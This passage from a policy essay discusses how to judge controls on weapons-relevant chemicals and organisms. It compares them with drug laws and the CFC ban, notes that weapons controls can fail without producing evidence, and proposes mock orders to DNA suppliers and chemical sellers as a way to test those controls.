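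How much one success matters depends on the weapon. A group that gets a tenth of the chemicals it wanted can do less damage, so a law that reduces volume also reduces harm, and in this respect the drug evidence applies reasonably well. It hardly applies to a contagious organism, which multiplies after a single release, so a control on such an organism has to be judged by *P* alone.

The chemicals used in home-made bombs would be a closer comparison than drugs, because bombers are also few and need to succeed only once. The European Union has restricted sales of several of these chemicals to the public since 2014. But bombings are rare and have other causes too, so it is hard to show how many such rules have prevented.

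Weapons controls can fail without producing any evidence, which was not true of drug laws or the CFC ban. When those failed, evidence appeared within months or years, such as falling drug prices, more hospital admissions or a change in the atmosphere. With weapons, officials might be restricting a chemical that no weapon maker would use, burdening small buyers while a large source stays open, or pushing customers towards a country with weaker rules. Regulators made the same kinds of mistakes with drugs, and researchers found them because they could measure the drug market. The first sign that a weapons control has failed could be an attack, and years without one could mean either that the control works or that nobody has attempted one.

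Governments can get some evidence by testing their own controls. The mock orders that American and European legislators have proposed for DNA suppliers would estimate *b* directly, and inspectors could test sellers of sensitive chemicals the same way. Such tests are cheap compared with the harm they might prevent. But they cover only the dangers that the testers think of, and they can't measure *n*, the number of people who are trying.
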